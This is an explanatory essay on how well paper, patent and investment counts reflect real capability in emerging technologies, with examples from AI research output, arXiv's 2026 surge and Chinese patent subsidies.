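# Do publication, patent and investment counts track real capability in emerging technologies?

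## What is being counted, and what capability means

Outsiders can seldom see directly how good an emerging technology is, or who is best at it. Governments, investors and forecasters therefore use scientific papers, patents and investment, which are recorded and easy to count, as proxies for capability. Capability here means what a technology, or the people who hold it, can do, judged by performance on a stated function. Economists have argued for more than half a century over how closely the proxies track capability, and the answer matters for research budgets, regulation and forecasts.

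In artificial intelligence, patent counts and capability rank countries differently. Of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, 74.2% went to China and 12.1% to the United States, according to Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2026*. Yet when the research group Epoch AI compared models on an index of capabilities, using data up to December 2025, it found that every frontier model since 2023 came from the United States and that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average. These figures can both be right, since patent counts record legal grants and the index is based on test scores. A reader who used the patent counts to judge capability would therefore rank the two countries in the wrong order.

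### What makes a technology "emerging"

Analysts often rank countries in "emerging technologies" without defining the phrase. *What Is an Emerging Technology?* (Rotolo, Hicks and Martin, 2015) compared twelve earlier definitions and drew five attributes from them. By its definition, an emerging technology is radically novel, grows fast relative to others in its domain, and is coherent, meaning that it remains recognisable as a distinct thing over time. It could also have a considerable effect on the economy or society, and it is uncertain because most of that effect lies in the future. A technology is radically novel if it does a job on a new basic principle, as the electric car does, or if it enters a domain where nobody had used it before. Wireless, for example, began as laboratory equipment for measuring electromagnetic waves and was novel again each time it moved to a new domain, first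 lighthouses, then broadcasting and later Wi-Fi.

They complain that techniques for detecting emergence "lack strong connections to well thought out concepts", and that many studies start counting without defining anything first. Of the twelve definitions, nine mention impact, seven uncertainty, three growth and two novelty. Counting studies, by contrast, mostly measure growth and novelty, take impact for granted and hardly address uncertainty, probably because documents are easy to plot by year.

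Analysts can chart a field's growth quite well in hindsight, but few papers and patents exist while a technology is first taking shape, so the counts are weakest when a warning would be most useful. Most studies also look back at technologies that emerged. Rotolo and colleagues point out that these studies lack a comparison group of technologies that had the potential to emerge but never did. Without such a group, nobody can work out how often a rising count is a false alarm.

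### Three meanings of capability

"Capability" also needs a careful definition. It can be tested with a performance metric, a number for how well a technology does its job, such as watts per dollar for solar panels. Analysts still have to specify whose performance counts and under what conditions.

Capability can mean the best performance anyone has shown. A single demonstration can set this level, which describes the world as a whole rather than any one country. It is a lower bound on what has been achieved, because some of the best work stays private. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares publicly available AI models by their scores and adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

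Capability can also mean what a particular country or firm is able to do, and a gap in time is often the easiest measure of this to understand. Raschka takes a trailing model's score, finds the day a rival first matched it, and counts the days since. On 3 December 2026, the best model anyone could download, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that an American model had reached 93 days earlier. Being able to build a model is different from having one, since a country that could not have built Kimi can still run it.

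Capability can also mean what people can produce reliably and at scale, which may lag far behind what they can demonstrate. The technical chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts robots' success rate at 89.4% on a set of simulated manipulation tasks and at 12% on real household tasks. Driverless taxis have come further. Waymo, an American operator, reached roughly 450,000 trips a week in 2025, though in cities with generally favourable weather and with people off-site ready to take over. A claim that robots can do housework, or that a country has a technology, may therefore be true in one of these senses and false in the other two.

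Measured performance is a better indicator of capability than a count of documents, but it also needs checking because the tests can be flawed. AI models now score so high on some tests that the results no longer distinguish between them, and a Stanford review of nine widely used benchmarks found that between 2% and 42% of the questions in each were invalid.

### From money to use

A chain connects the things people count with the thing they care about. Money pays for research effort. Effort yields knowledge, some of which people write up as papers or file as patents. Knowledge improves performance, and performance, at the right price, leads to use. The economists Pakes and Griliches drew the early part of this chain as a path diagram, in which a "knowledge production function" turns past research spending R and a disturbance term U into inventions k:

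k = f(R, U)

U covers whatever spending does not explain, such as luck or the difficulty of the problem, so the same budget can produce a great deal or almost nothing.

Papers and patents are mostly by-products of this chain. The work behind a paper may make a solar panel more efficient, but the paper itself usually does not. A firm can improve performance while keeping its work secret, and a laboratory under pressure to publish may produce papers without improving performance. Document counts and performance are therefore both effects of research effort, and each is only loosely related to it. As a hypothetical example, suppose research effort correlates at 0.7 with papers and at 0.7 with performance, the relations are linear, and nothing else connects papers to performance. Papers and performance then correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and papers account for only about a quarter of the variation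 in performance (0.49² ≈ 0.24).

Each count catches the process at a different place.

| Count | What it observes directly | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | Money that funders commit to research or firms | Whether the money bought any progress |
| Publications | Research that someone chose to write up openly | Secret work, and whether the result holds up in practice |
| Patents | Inventions that someone chose to claim | Unpatented work, and whether anyone uses the invention |
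| Citations | Attention from later papers or patents | Recent work, and useful work that few people cite |
| Performance metric | Results on a stated task | Cost and reliability, unless the metric includes them |
| Sales or deployment | Use | Capability that nobody has yet brought to market |

Better performance can also raise the counts, because a technology that starts to work draws investors and researchers. Forecasters therefore need to know the lead time, which is how long a change in a count comes before the matching change in capability. Lead time is negative when investment follows success.

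A count that runs two years ahead of capability gives no warning if it reaches the analyst two years late. The patent figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 survey, for example, stop at 2024. Rotolo and colleagues suggest that funding records could show growth sooner than papers or patents do, but they also note that these records are patchy. The main databases cover large public funders and charities but miss many small funders, which may matter most in a technology's first years.

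### Three questions for the counts

People use these counts to judge whether a technology is advancing, who is ahead, and when some milestone will arrive. A count can be useful for one of these questions but not another, because each requires the count to match measured performance in a different way.

To show whether a technology is advancing, a count should speed up when the performance metric speeds up and flatten when it flattens. It is not enough for both to rise, since almost everything in a busy field rises. Granted AI patents rose from 3,866 in 2010 to 131,121 in 2024, or about 29% a year. AI papers rose from roughly 102,000 in 2013 to about 258,000 in 2024, or about 9% a year. Both series, from Stanford HAI, show AI research growing, but patents grew about three times as fast as papers. The number of models that Epoch AI lists as notable, for advancing the state of the art, historical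 importance or high citation, fell in 2025 while benchmark scores climbed.

Who is ahead is a question of rank, and some errors that distort a growth figure leave rank unchanged. If every patent office doubled its grants, the field would appear to boom, but the order of countries would stay the same. Other errors mainly distort rank. If one government starts paying its inventors to file, its country rises in the ranking although nobody's technology has changed. A count's accuracy on growth is therefore little evidence that it ranks countries correctly.

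Milestones are the hardest case because they depend on level. To date a milestone, a forecaster needs to know how far the performance metric has to go and its improvement rate, the yearly exponential rate at which it grows. A count doesn't provide either; ten thousand papers on fusion do not correspond to any quantity of electricity. To get a date from paper counts, the forecaster must find a steady past relation between papers and performance, then assume that it will hold. A claim that patents "correlate with progress" means different things depending on whether levels, growth rates or ranks were compared.

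### Three positions

The dispute over the value of counts is old. Pakes and Griliches complained that professional opinion had hardly moved past a disagreement among the economists Kuznets, Sanders and Schmookler, published in 1962. Three positions are worth testing.

The most hopeful view is that counts give early warning of future capability. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank, runs a tracker of 74 technologies that counts each country's papers among the 10% most cited over five years. The Strategist's *ASPI's Critical Technology Tracker* (2025), an article on the institute's commentary site, calls a country's result a "lead indicator of its future science and technology capability". The Strategist's coverage of the 2026 update acknowledges that the tracker does not measure a country's current level, but warns that Western countries have less and less time to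 reverse their losses. The reasoning is sensible, because research usually comes before products and a country with many strong researchers has something to build on. American intelligence agencies have acted on a similar idea. In 2011 their research arm, IARPA, funded a programme called FUSE to detect emerging technologies early by mining the full text of papers and patents. If this view is right, countries that lead in papers today should lead in measured performance some years later, and fields with an early surge of papers should be the ones that go on to improve.

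Sceptics reply that the counts measure effort and fashion. Moed (2017), in *Applied Evaluative Informetrics*, argues that such indicators show "attention, visibility or short term impact", and that only history can settle what contributed to progress. Moed likens unreflecting belief in them to magical thinking, in which people mistake a symbol for the thing and try to change the thing by acting on the symbol. Moed is writing about the assessment of academic research, but the argument applies easily to technologies. Rotolo and colleagues describe how hype can affect a whole field. Nanotechnology's proponents, for example, had reason to present a miscellany of materials research as one coherent field to win government money. Counts can also reflect the resources of the office that produces them, and Griliches (1990), in *Patent Statistics as Economic Indicators*, traced the fall in American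 patent grants during the 1970s to tight budgets at the Patent Office. If the sceptics are right, a change in a label, an incentive or a budget should make counts jump without a matching jump in performance.

Griliches nevertheless concluded that patent data remained a "unique resource" for studying technical change. His conclusion leaves room for a third view, that counts work once analysts weight them for quality and combine them. Griliches, Pakes and Hall (1986), in *The Value of Patents as Indicators of Inventive Activity*, saw promise in renewal records. An owner must pay to keep a patent in force, so a renewal is some evidence of what the owner thinks it is worth, and weighting by renewals discounts patents that are soon abandoned. ASPI argues similarly that separating high-impact papers from low-quality ones is critical when estimating a nation's technical capability, so its early-warning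 claim already depends on a weighting. Moed would use indicators alongside expert judgement, and Rotolo and colleagues would add a close reading of news, review articles and policy documents.

Papers are usually weighted by citations, but citations are a form of attention, so the weighting can reintroduce the effects of fashion. Combining counts helps only where their errors differ. A national campaign that raises spending, papers and patents together will raise any average of the three. With enough possible weights, some blend will always fit the past, so the fair test is on technologies that weren't used to choose the weights. Rotolo and colleagues wanted something close to this in 2015, a standard dataset for comparing all the detection methods, because each study was using its own data.

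## Publication counts: how they are made, and how inflation and secrecy distort them

Stanford HAI's figure of about 258,000 AI papers for 2024 rests on several choices that another analyst could reasonably have made differently. Analysts must pick a database, set a field boundary (the rule that decides which papers belong to the technology), divide credit among countries and decide whether to give highly cited papers more weight. Any of these choices can change a country's rank while its research stays the same.

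### Which papers count

Stanford HAI takes its records from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of scholarly work, and uses only those in English, so its total excludes research published only in Chinese or Japanese. The choice of database matters more for some countries than for others. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito (2021), in *The link between countries' economic and scientific wealth has a complex dependence*, compared two sources for the physical sciences and engineering: the Leiden Ranking, which covers 1,225 universities, and InCites, a commercial database. InCites held about five times as many papers, but countries' totals in the two sources correlated at 0.96 after the researchers excluded the United States, which was an outlier, and China, Russia and India, which departed from the general trend. The sources therefore agree well for most countries but less well for these four, which include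 some that analysts most want to rank.

Stanford HAI uses an automatic classifier to decide from each record's title and abstract whether it concerns AI. The classifier matches the text against a list of 15,000 computer science topics, first exactly and then by similar meaning, before dropping outliers and adding broader headings. In 2024 it classified 40.9% of all computer science papers as AI. The count covers only computer science, so it may miss a biology paper that relies on AI. Disputes over search terms have been worse in fields without a settled vocabulary, such as nanotechnology.

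Small differences in which papers are counted can change the results. Two studies measured the 2026 surge in mathematics papers on arXiv, the server where mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists post papers before peer review. Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *The Generative AI Gold Rush in Theoretical and Computational Research*, counted every paper that arXiv lists under mathematics, including those whose main subject is something else, and found a rise of 33.5% between January–August 2025 and the same months of 2026. Contaldi (2026), in *Is the arXiv Apocalypse upon us?*, excluded papers also listed under computer science, added September, and found a rise of 43.6%. September set a record, so the extra month explains part of the difference.

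Better-checked counts take longer to appear. The newest paper figures in Stanford HAI's 2026 report are for 2024. Almost a quarter of that year's AI papers, about 62,500, were in repositories such as arXiv, and some of them will be counted as journal papers once journals publish them. Contaldi's analysis, dated 27 October 2026, includes submissions up to 23 October. A forecaster who wants figures that recent has to accept papers that no referee has read and nobody has had time to cite.

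### Which country gets the credit

Stanford HAI gives one full credit to each country with an author on a paper. If two authors work in the United States and one in China, each country receives one credit. Fractional counting would divide a single credit, for example two-thirds to the United States and one-third to China. The choice of rule can reverse a ranking. Suppose country A publishes 100 papers on its own, while country B publishes 60 on its own and 60 in equal partnership with a third country. Full counting puts B ahead by 120 to 100, and fractional counting puts A ahead by 100 to 90.

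Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito prefer fractional counting, which they say describes research performance more accurately. The choice is less clear for judging capability, because a country that supplied two of a paper's ten authors did only part of the work but has people who know how it was done.

Missing data can matter more than the credit rule. Stanford HAI could not assign a country to 39.3% of its 2024 total, because OpenAlex had missing or incomplete data on authors' institutions. The published shares add up to 100%, so they must be shares of credits rather than of papers. The table shows how the national shares change under two ways of treating the unknown portion.

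| | Published share, 2024 | Share with unknowns left out | Share if every unknown belonged to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 17.8% | 29.2% | 57.0% |
| Europe | 11.1% | 18.2% | 50.3% |
| India | 7.6% | 12.4% | 46.8% |
| United States | 7.3% | 12.0% | 46.5% |

Excluding papers whose country is unknown means dividing each share by 0.6075, the fraction with a known country, which gives China about 29% and the United States about 12%. This is the sensible default, but it assumes that the excluded papers come from the same mix of countries as the rest. The last column gives the extremes if they do not.

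China's lead over the United States is still fairly certain. The gap is 10.5 percentage points of the total, so the American share of the papers whose country is unknown would have to exceed the Chinese share by about 27 points to close it. The trend is much less certain, because the American share fell by three points in 2024, the same year the unknown share jumped, and a larger unknown share tends to shrink every named country's share. Some of the apparent American decline may therefore come from faulty records.

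Much of this gap in the data looks avoidable. Bekkerman, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science*, had a harder problem because their two archives record no affiliations. They searched the full text of 2.5 million papers, first for email addresses, then for country names in the header, and then for country names anywhere else. Some names were ambiguous, since Georgia could be a country or an American state and Jordan a country or a person, but the researchers still found a country for 92% of the papers.

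### Weighting papers by citations

In Stanford HAI's figures for 2024, counting citations instead of papers narrows the gap between China and the United States. China had 2.4 times as many AI papers as the United States but only 1.6 times as many citations (20.6% of the world total against 12.6%). ASPI's tracker counts only the most-cited 10% of papers. Recent papers are the hardest to weight by citations, because citations take years to build up. Stanford HAI warns that its list of each year's 100 most-cited papers can still change.

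A less familiar problem is that citations favour research that other researchers build on, which may not be the research that improves a product. Rodríguez-Navarro and Brito work through an example. They take the share of a country's papers that reach the world's top 10% by citations and call it e. Because citations follow a regular statistical pattern (a power law), the chance that one of the country's papers reaches the top x% is then

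e^(2 − log₁₀ x)

With x = 10 the exponent is 1 and the chance is e itself. With x = 1 it is e squared.

Their imaginary country publishes 15,000 papers a year in a technical field. About every two years it wins a major prize, which goes to papers in the top 0.005%. Two-thirds of its papers report small improvements to devices, and few researchers cite them (e = 0.015). The remaining 5,000 are basic science (e = 0.12). Pooled, the papers have e = 0.05, half the world average of 0.10, and the formula predicts one prize every 26 years. Applied to the 5,000 basic science papers alone, it correctly predicts one about every two years.

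They consider Japan the clearest real case of a country that looks weak on this measure because so much of its research serves industry. Research on rechargeable lithium batteries shows what the measure discounts. The field has produced more than 200,000 papers, many of them describing construction details or particular uses, which patents cite but journal articles seldom do. Yet small improvements of this kind account for most of the change in everyday devices. Citation weighting may therefore help identify who is making discoveries but make it harder to see who can build a better battery.

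### Papers written for the count

Inflation here means a rise in papers without a matching rise in capability. Its oldest cause is that universities reward researchers for publishing. They award jobs, promotions and grants partly on publication records, and Chinese universities also paid cash bonuses for papers in international journals until the government told them to stop in 2020. Businesses called paper mills sell authorship of fabricated or formulaic papers to people who need publications and can't produce them. The publisher Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 articles in 2023 after discovering large-scale manipulation of its peer review, and a count made the year before would have included many of them.

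Formulaic papers are not necessarily fraudulent. *Generative Models Erode Human Temporal Learning Through Market Selection* (2026) cites two studies of papers that use public data from NHANES, an American health survey, to test whether a single factor is associated with a single disease. Suchak and colleagues found that these papers appeared at a steady rate for nearly a decade, then increased about 47-fold around the time AI writing tools became widely available. Maupin and colleagues found hundreds that analysed exactly the same pairs of factor and disease. The timing of the increase suggests that AI tools contributed, though the template was easy to copy without them.

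Moed's useful test for such cases is whether research performance also improves when researchers change their behaviour in response to an indicator. The change alone proves little, because people always change their behaviour when someone counts it. Moed judges that in some cases researchers have plainly manipulated the indicator with no benefit to performance.

### How much AI writing tools have added

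In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2025), Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues made the best-known attempt to measure how much large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, raise researchers' output. They collected 2.1 million preprints from January 2018 to June 2024, of which 1.2 million came from arXiv, 221,000 from the biology server bioRxiv and 676,000 from SSRN, which serves the social sciences, law and the humanities. To detect AI-assisted writing, they had an OpenAI model rewrite abstracts from before 2023 and compared word frequencies in the two versions. They dated each author's adoption of LLMs to the author's first flagged abstract, then compared output before and after that date with that of similar authors who had no flagged abstracts.

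Researchers who adopted AI tools posted 36.2% more papers on arXiv, 52.9% more on bioRxiv and 59.8% more on SSRN. The gain ranged from 23.7% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries to 89.3% for authors with Asian names at Asian institutions, which is consistent with the tools mainly saving people the effort of writing in a foreign language. If so, AI will have raised paper counts more in some countries than in others because of language.

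There were also signs of weaker papers. Among manuscripts written without AI help, those with more complex prose were more likely to reach a peer-reviewed journal or conference. The relation was reversed for AI-assisted manuscripts, so polished writing was no longer a sign of good work.

The 36% figure did not hold up well. Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that the method of dating adoption can create a gain out of nothing. If the detector flags any given paper with probability p, the chance of at least one flag in a month with n papers is

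1 − (1 − p)^n

which rises with n. The month before the first flag is, by definition, a month without flags, and such months tend to be unproductive ones. Output then returns to normal and looks like growth. In their simplest model the false gain is 1/(1 − p) − 1, whatever the author's usual output.

They also tried a detector that could not detect AI, because it simply flagged any abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find". It gave an average effect of 0.37 on a logarithmic scale, compared with 0.36 when they repeated the original analysis.

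Kusumegi and colleagues accepted that the bias exists but disputed its size in their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026). They report that their detector flagged 14.7% of papers, a rate at which the simple model gives a false gain of about 17%, roughly half of the original 36%. One new test took authors whose papers the detector had flagged in 2023 and compared their output in the first half of 2024 with the first half of 2022, so that the dating rule could not interfere. Output was 17% higher, but this test had no control group. Another test, with a deliberately cautious control group, found an increase of about 7%. They do not claim that any of these results shows a causal effect. Early chatbots were probably associated with a modest rise in papers per author, well below the study's original headline figures.

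### The surge of 2026

All of that evidence predates AI agents, which can carry out a long research task with little supervision. To avoid the problems with detectors, Contaldi instead fitted a steady growth rate and a seasonal pattern to arXiv's monthly submissions and looked for dates when growth changed. The number of papers without a computer science listing grew by 8.1% a year from January 2022 to November 2025, close to arXiv's historical rate, so the arrival of ChatGPT had no visible effect on it. From December 2025 to September 2026, the number was 17% above that trend. Mathematics submissions were 27% above their own trend, and their monthly total rose from 3,945 in September 2025 to 8,203 a year later.

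The pattern across fields suggests that AI agents are the cause. Theoretical and experimental particle physicists share conferences and funders, but only the theorists can do all their work at a desk. Growth in theory papers rose from 4.3% in 2025 to 21.6% in 2026, while growth in experimental papers slowed from 13.8% to 10.6%. In mathematics, two-thirds of the rise came from an increase in the number of distinct authors, so a few prolific authors were not responsible for most of it. For Contaldi's own paper, an AI agent gathered the data, ran the statistics and wrote the first draft in under four hours, work that Contaldi thinks would otherwise have taken at least a week.

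Nee and colleagues got a smaller figure for mathematics by comparing it with a weighted mixture of other arXiv fields that had tracked it closely up to 2025. Mathematics was 11.9% above the mixture in the first eight months of 2026. The other fields were also rising, so this measures only how far mathematics pulled ahead of them. The statistical evidence is suggestive but not strong. Mathematics showed the largest break of the 15 fields they tested this way, which would happen by chance one time in fifteen.

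Bekkerman and colleagues seem to disagree, but their data end in 2025, before most of the surge. They found that the vocabulary, structure and range of topics in scientific writing mostly continued along earlier trends after 2022, though 1,066 of the 14,484 common words they tracked changed noticeably in frequency.

Contaldi found no excess over the trend in arXiv's main AI category. The category had already been growing by 47% a year, so it could add a great many papers without exceeding that trend. A rule change may also have contributed. 404 Media reported that in late 2025 arXiv began to restrict review articles and opinion papers in computer science because it was receiving so many AI-generated ones.

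Further restrictions followed in 2026. CERN Courier (2026) reported that authors who post unchecked AI output risk a year's suspension. After arXiv received a record 40,363 papers in September, twice as many as two years earlier, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced that each person may submit at most two new papers a month from 1 October. The limit had little visible effect in its first three weeks, but if the count flattens in 2027, analysts will have to determine whether slower research or tighter rules caused it. Contaldi concludes that publication counts in the affected fields from before the end of 2025 can no longer be compared with later ones.

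### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Retraction Watch reported that they contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, and that the company withdrew three manuscripts over a sign error (*OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The 722 manuscripts equal about 9% of the mathematics papers in Contaldi's count for September, the busiest month on record. If they were counted like other papers, one company would appear to publish as much as a large national research community.

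OpenAI's release of 722 manuscripts is strong evidence of capability, but the count is the least informative part of it because there were almost two manuscripts for every problem solved or advanced. The success rate is a better measure. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, so it solved or advanced about 9% of them. The Xena Project (2026), a group that promotes computer-checked mathematics, reported that about 45% of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, and those proofs are correct regardless of the number of manuscripts.

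The count also depended on OpenAI's choices. With the same model, the company could have posted nothing, or run 40,000 problems and posted thousands of papers. In human research, a paper takes months of skilled work, so the number of papers is tied to the amount of effort behind them. That link is very weak when a company can produce hundreds of manuscripts by buying computing time.

A count of AI papers would probably miss these manuscripts anyway, because they are about mathematics and a classifier that looks for computer science topics in titles and abstracts is unlikely to pick them up. The same is true of much of the 2026 surge on arXiv, so some of the most striking evidence of progress in AI is appearing in the publication counts of other fields.

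### When researchers stop publishing

Papers can also disappear as a technology becomes more important. In 1940 the Soviet physicists Georgy Flyorov and Konstantin Petrzhak discovered that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger. Early in 1942 Flyorov, by then an air force lieutenant, looked through foreign journals for reactions to the discovery and found none. The leading American and British nuclear physicists had stopped publishing on fission. Flyorov concluded that the work had become secret because it could lead to a bomb, and wrote to Stalin that April urging a Soviet programme.

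The inference was right. American physicists had begun to hold back fission papers in 1940, and a project to build a bomb was under way. But Soviet spies had already reported on the British effort in 1941, so Stalin's government did not depend on Flyorov to learn of it.

Flyorov had good reason to expect papers. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics in 1939, and the people who had fallen silent were its best-known specialists. If a group normally publishes m papers in a period, and papers appear independently at a steady rate, the chance that it publishes none by luck is e^(−m), where e is here the mathematical constant 2.718. That chance is 37% for a group that expects one paper and 0.7% for a group that expects five. A gap in the output of a small or young field is therefore very weak evidence of secrecy.

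A silence that isn't due to chance can still have an ordinary cause. Money runs out, an idea fails, a field changes its name, or a war sends physicists to work on radar. Suppose an intelligence agency watches 100 active fields, three of which hide a secret programme. If 80% of secret programmes cause a visible silence, and 5% of the other fields go quiet for ordinary reasons, the agency can expect 2.4 true alarms and 4.9 false ones, so about two in three alarms would be false. These rates are invented, and real ones can't be estimated from Flyorov's success, because someone who drew the same conclusion from a similar silence and was wrong would seldom appear in a history book.

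A fall in published papers is more likely to reflect secrecy when there is other evidence that the work continues. In AI, that evidence comes from the products companies sell. According to Stanford HAI, industry produced 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. Yet companies made 87 of the 95 notable AI models of 2025, and developers released 80 of the 95 without their training code. The fall in papers is probably smaller than it looks. Google alone appears on seven of the top 100 papers for 2024, so the count of six must exclude at least some papers that companies wrote with outsiders, and a move towards joint work would lower the count. Even so, companies are clearly telling outsiders less about how they build their models.

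When companies keep their research secret, they hide their methods more than their capability, since anyone can test a model that is on sale. Publication counts will therefore understate the strength of a country whose best work happens in companies, and make a country whose best work happens in universities look stronger by comparison. Patent counts do not fully correct this, because companies can also keep inventions secret instead of patenting them.

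Unreleased models are harder to judge. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026) that each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. The Record (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* that Britain's cybersecurity agency had confirmed the discovery was new and valid. OpenAI, which had posted hundreds of mathematics papers two months earlier, published none of the mathematics behind this discovery.

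Flyorov's method would not have revealed this discovery, because nobody expected a steady run of papers on it and so there was no gap to notice. The better clue came from a well-informed organisation, the US National Security Agency. On 2 December, three days before the announcement, it urged operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to newer encryption standards.

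## Patent counts: what they register and why countries differ

A company that makes a discovery can keep it secret or apply for a patent. A patent gives its owner the right to stop others from making, using or selling an invention, usually for up to 20 years from filing. In exchange, the owner must publish a description of how the invention works. A patent count therefore depends on how many inventors choose to patent, which varies widely between industries and countries.

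### Patents or secrecy

The best-known evidence on this choice is *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000), a report on a 1994 survey of 1,478 research laboratories at American manufacturers. Managers estimated what share of their innovations each method had effectively protected. For new products, the average was 35% for patents, 51% for secrecy and 53% for reaching the market first. For new manufacturing processes, it was 23% for patents and 51% for secrecy. A rival can buy a product and take it apart but seldom sees inside the factory. A firm that patents a process therefore gives away its method and may never find out who copied it.

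Patents protected about half of new products in the drug industry and about a quarter in semiconductors. Chip makers still patent heavily, partly for reasons other than preventing copying. In the survey, 82% of respondents who had patented products said they did so partly to block rivals from patenting related inventions, and nearly half wanted patents to use in negotiations. Patents per research dollar are also an unreliable measure of an industry's willingness to patent. Griliches found that this ratio was much lower for drug firms than for paper firms, although drug firms rated patents as far more effective. Strong protection encourages firms to spend more on research, which lowers the ratio.

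### From filing to grant

One of Stanford HAI's examples of an AI patent is a headset that uses machine learning to show the wearer a three-dimensional view of the surroundings. Its number shows that the American patent office published the application in 2023. Patent offices normally publish applications about 18 months after the first filing, so the inventors probably filed in 2021 or 2022. Stanford HAI's report, which came out in 2026, dates the patent to 2025, presumably the year it was granted. Someone who relies on the report's grant counts would learn of this work four or five years after the inventors filed.

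After a first filing, the applicant has 12 months to file in other countries and keep the original date. In each office, an examiner searches earlier patents and papers to check that the invention is new and not obvious. The examiner often makes the applicant narrow the claims, the numbered sentences that define what the patent covers. The office then grants or refuses the patent, unless the applicant gives up first. American applicants who promise not to file abroad can ask the US office not to publish the application before the grant. Another of Stanford HAI's examples, a system for mapping hazards, has a number ending in B1, which means that the office did not publish it before granting it.

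Suppose an inventor files for the same invention in the United States, China and Europe, and the European office refuses it.

| Count | What it includes | What this invention adds | When outsiders can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications | Every filing, including those that offices later refuse | 3 | About 18 months after the first filing |
| Grants | Filings that passed examination | 2 | Often two to five years after filing |
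| Patent families | All filings for one invention, counted once | 1 | About 18 months after the first filing |

Offices announce their total filings sooner than this, but outsiders cannot sort applications by technology until they can read them.

Grant counts also depend on what share of applications a patent office approves and how quickly it examines them. In the 1970s, according to Griliches, Germany granted about 35% of applications, the United States about 65% and France more than 90%. China's patent office, the China National Intellectual Property Administration (CNIPA), reported in *China Reports Rise in Patents and Stronger IP Enforcement* that it had cut the average examination from 20 months at the end of 2020 to 15. If an office that grants 800,000 patents a year shortened its queue by five months, it would issue about 333,000 extra patents along the way without any increase in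 invention. Its grants would fall back once the queue stopped shrinking.

Analysts also have to decide which technology a patent belongs to. Griliches describes American statistics that showed Japanese aircraft patents growing fast when Japan had hardly any aircraft industry. The statisticians had assigned every engine patent to both cars and aircraft, and nearly all the Japanese ones were for car engines.

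### What Griliches found

Patent counts are much better at showing which firms do more research than at showing when a firm increases its research. In Griliches's 1990 survey, the median R² between patents and research spending was about 0.9 across firms, meaning that differences in spending accounted for about 90% of the differences in patents. The relation also appeared when researchers divided both figures by each firm's assets, so firm size alone doesn't explain it. Within a single firm over time, the median R² was only about 0.3. Firms tend to patent early in a project but spend most of the money later, on development, so a change in the yearly budget often reflects projects whose patents they have already filed.

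In the early 1950s, the economist Jacob Schmookler compared American patents with the economy's productivity and found little correlation. He later treated patents as a measure of inventive effort instead of its results. Writing almost four decades after Schmookler's comparison, Griliches knew of no study that had successfully linked firms' patenting to their later productivity growth.

Patents are also very unequal in value. In a 1957 survey of American patent owners, the average gain from patents that were in use and had made money was $577,000, but the median was about $25,000. European renewal records have a similar pattern. Owners let about half of patents lapse within ten years and kept about 10% for the full term. Between 5% and 10% of patents accounted for half the total value.

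Griliches worked out what this inequality does to a count. Suppose a firm's yearly number of patents varies randomly around an average of λ (as a Poisson variable), and each patent's value is an independent draw with mean μ and standard deviation τμ. The variance of the firm's total patent value is λμ²(1 + τ²), and the number of patents explains only λμ² of it. The count's share is therefore

1/(1 + τ²)

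With τ = 3.6, which is at the upper end of the estimates from renewal data, this is about 7%. An unusually high patent count in one year is therefore very weak evidence that a firm's new inventions are worth more.

Under the same assumptions, the typical variation in total value, as a fraction of its average, is √((1 + τ²)/λ). This is about 104% for a firm with 13 patents a year and 3% for a country with 15,000. Chance therefore has little effect on national totals, unless patent values are even more unequal than these estimates imply, as one analysis of the 1957 survey suggested they are. Differences between countries in the average value of a patent could distort comparisons more.

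### Chinese patent subsidies

Applicants from China filed 1.9 million patent applications in 2025 and applicants from the United States filed 489,766, according to figures from the United Nations' World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) reported in Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026). China's lead partly results from policy. Shanghai began to subsidise patent applications in 1999, and by 2007 nearly every province did. Local governments refunded fees, and some paid bonuses that made a worthless patent profitable. In 2010 China's patent office set a target of two million filings a year by 2015. Firms also needed intellectual property to qualify as high-technology enterprises, which pay 15% income tax instead of 25%.

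*Patent statistics: A good indicator for innovation in China?* (Dang and Motohashi, 2015) matched patents to large and medium-sized Chinese firms. It found that patents still correlated with research spending and financial results, but that patent subsidies had raised the number of patents by more than 30% and encouraged narrower claims. *Patent subsidy and patent filing in China* (Lei, Sun and Wright, 2012) studied the city of Zhangjiagang, which raised its subsidy in 2006. Compared with applicants in neighbouring cities, those in Zhangjiagang filed more applications but put fewer claims in each, which suggests that they were splitting inventions to collect more money.

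*Behind the recent surge of Chinese patenting* (Li, 2012) found that provincial subsidies had increased filings, but found no fall in the share of applications granted. This is only mildly reassuring, because examiners check whether an invention is new, not how valuable it is. *China as number one?* (Hu, Zhang and Zhao, 2017) found that during the surge from 2007 to 2011, patents had become less closely related to both research spending and labour productivity.

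Subsidies alone can't explain China's lead. If they still inflated the total by 30%, removing the excess would leave about 1.46 million applications, three times the American figure. The 30% estimate is for an earlier period, though, and adjusting the count doesn't correct for differences in quality.

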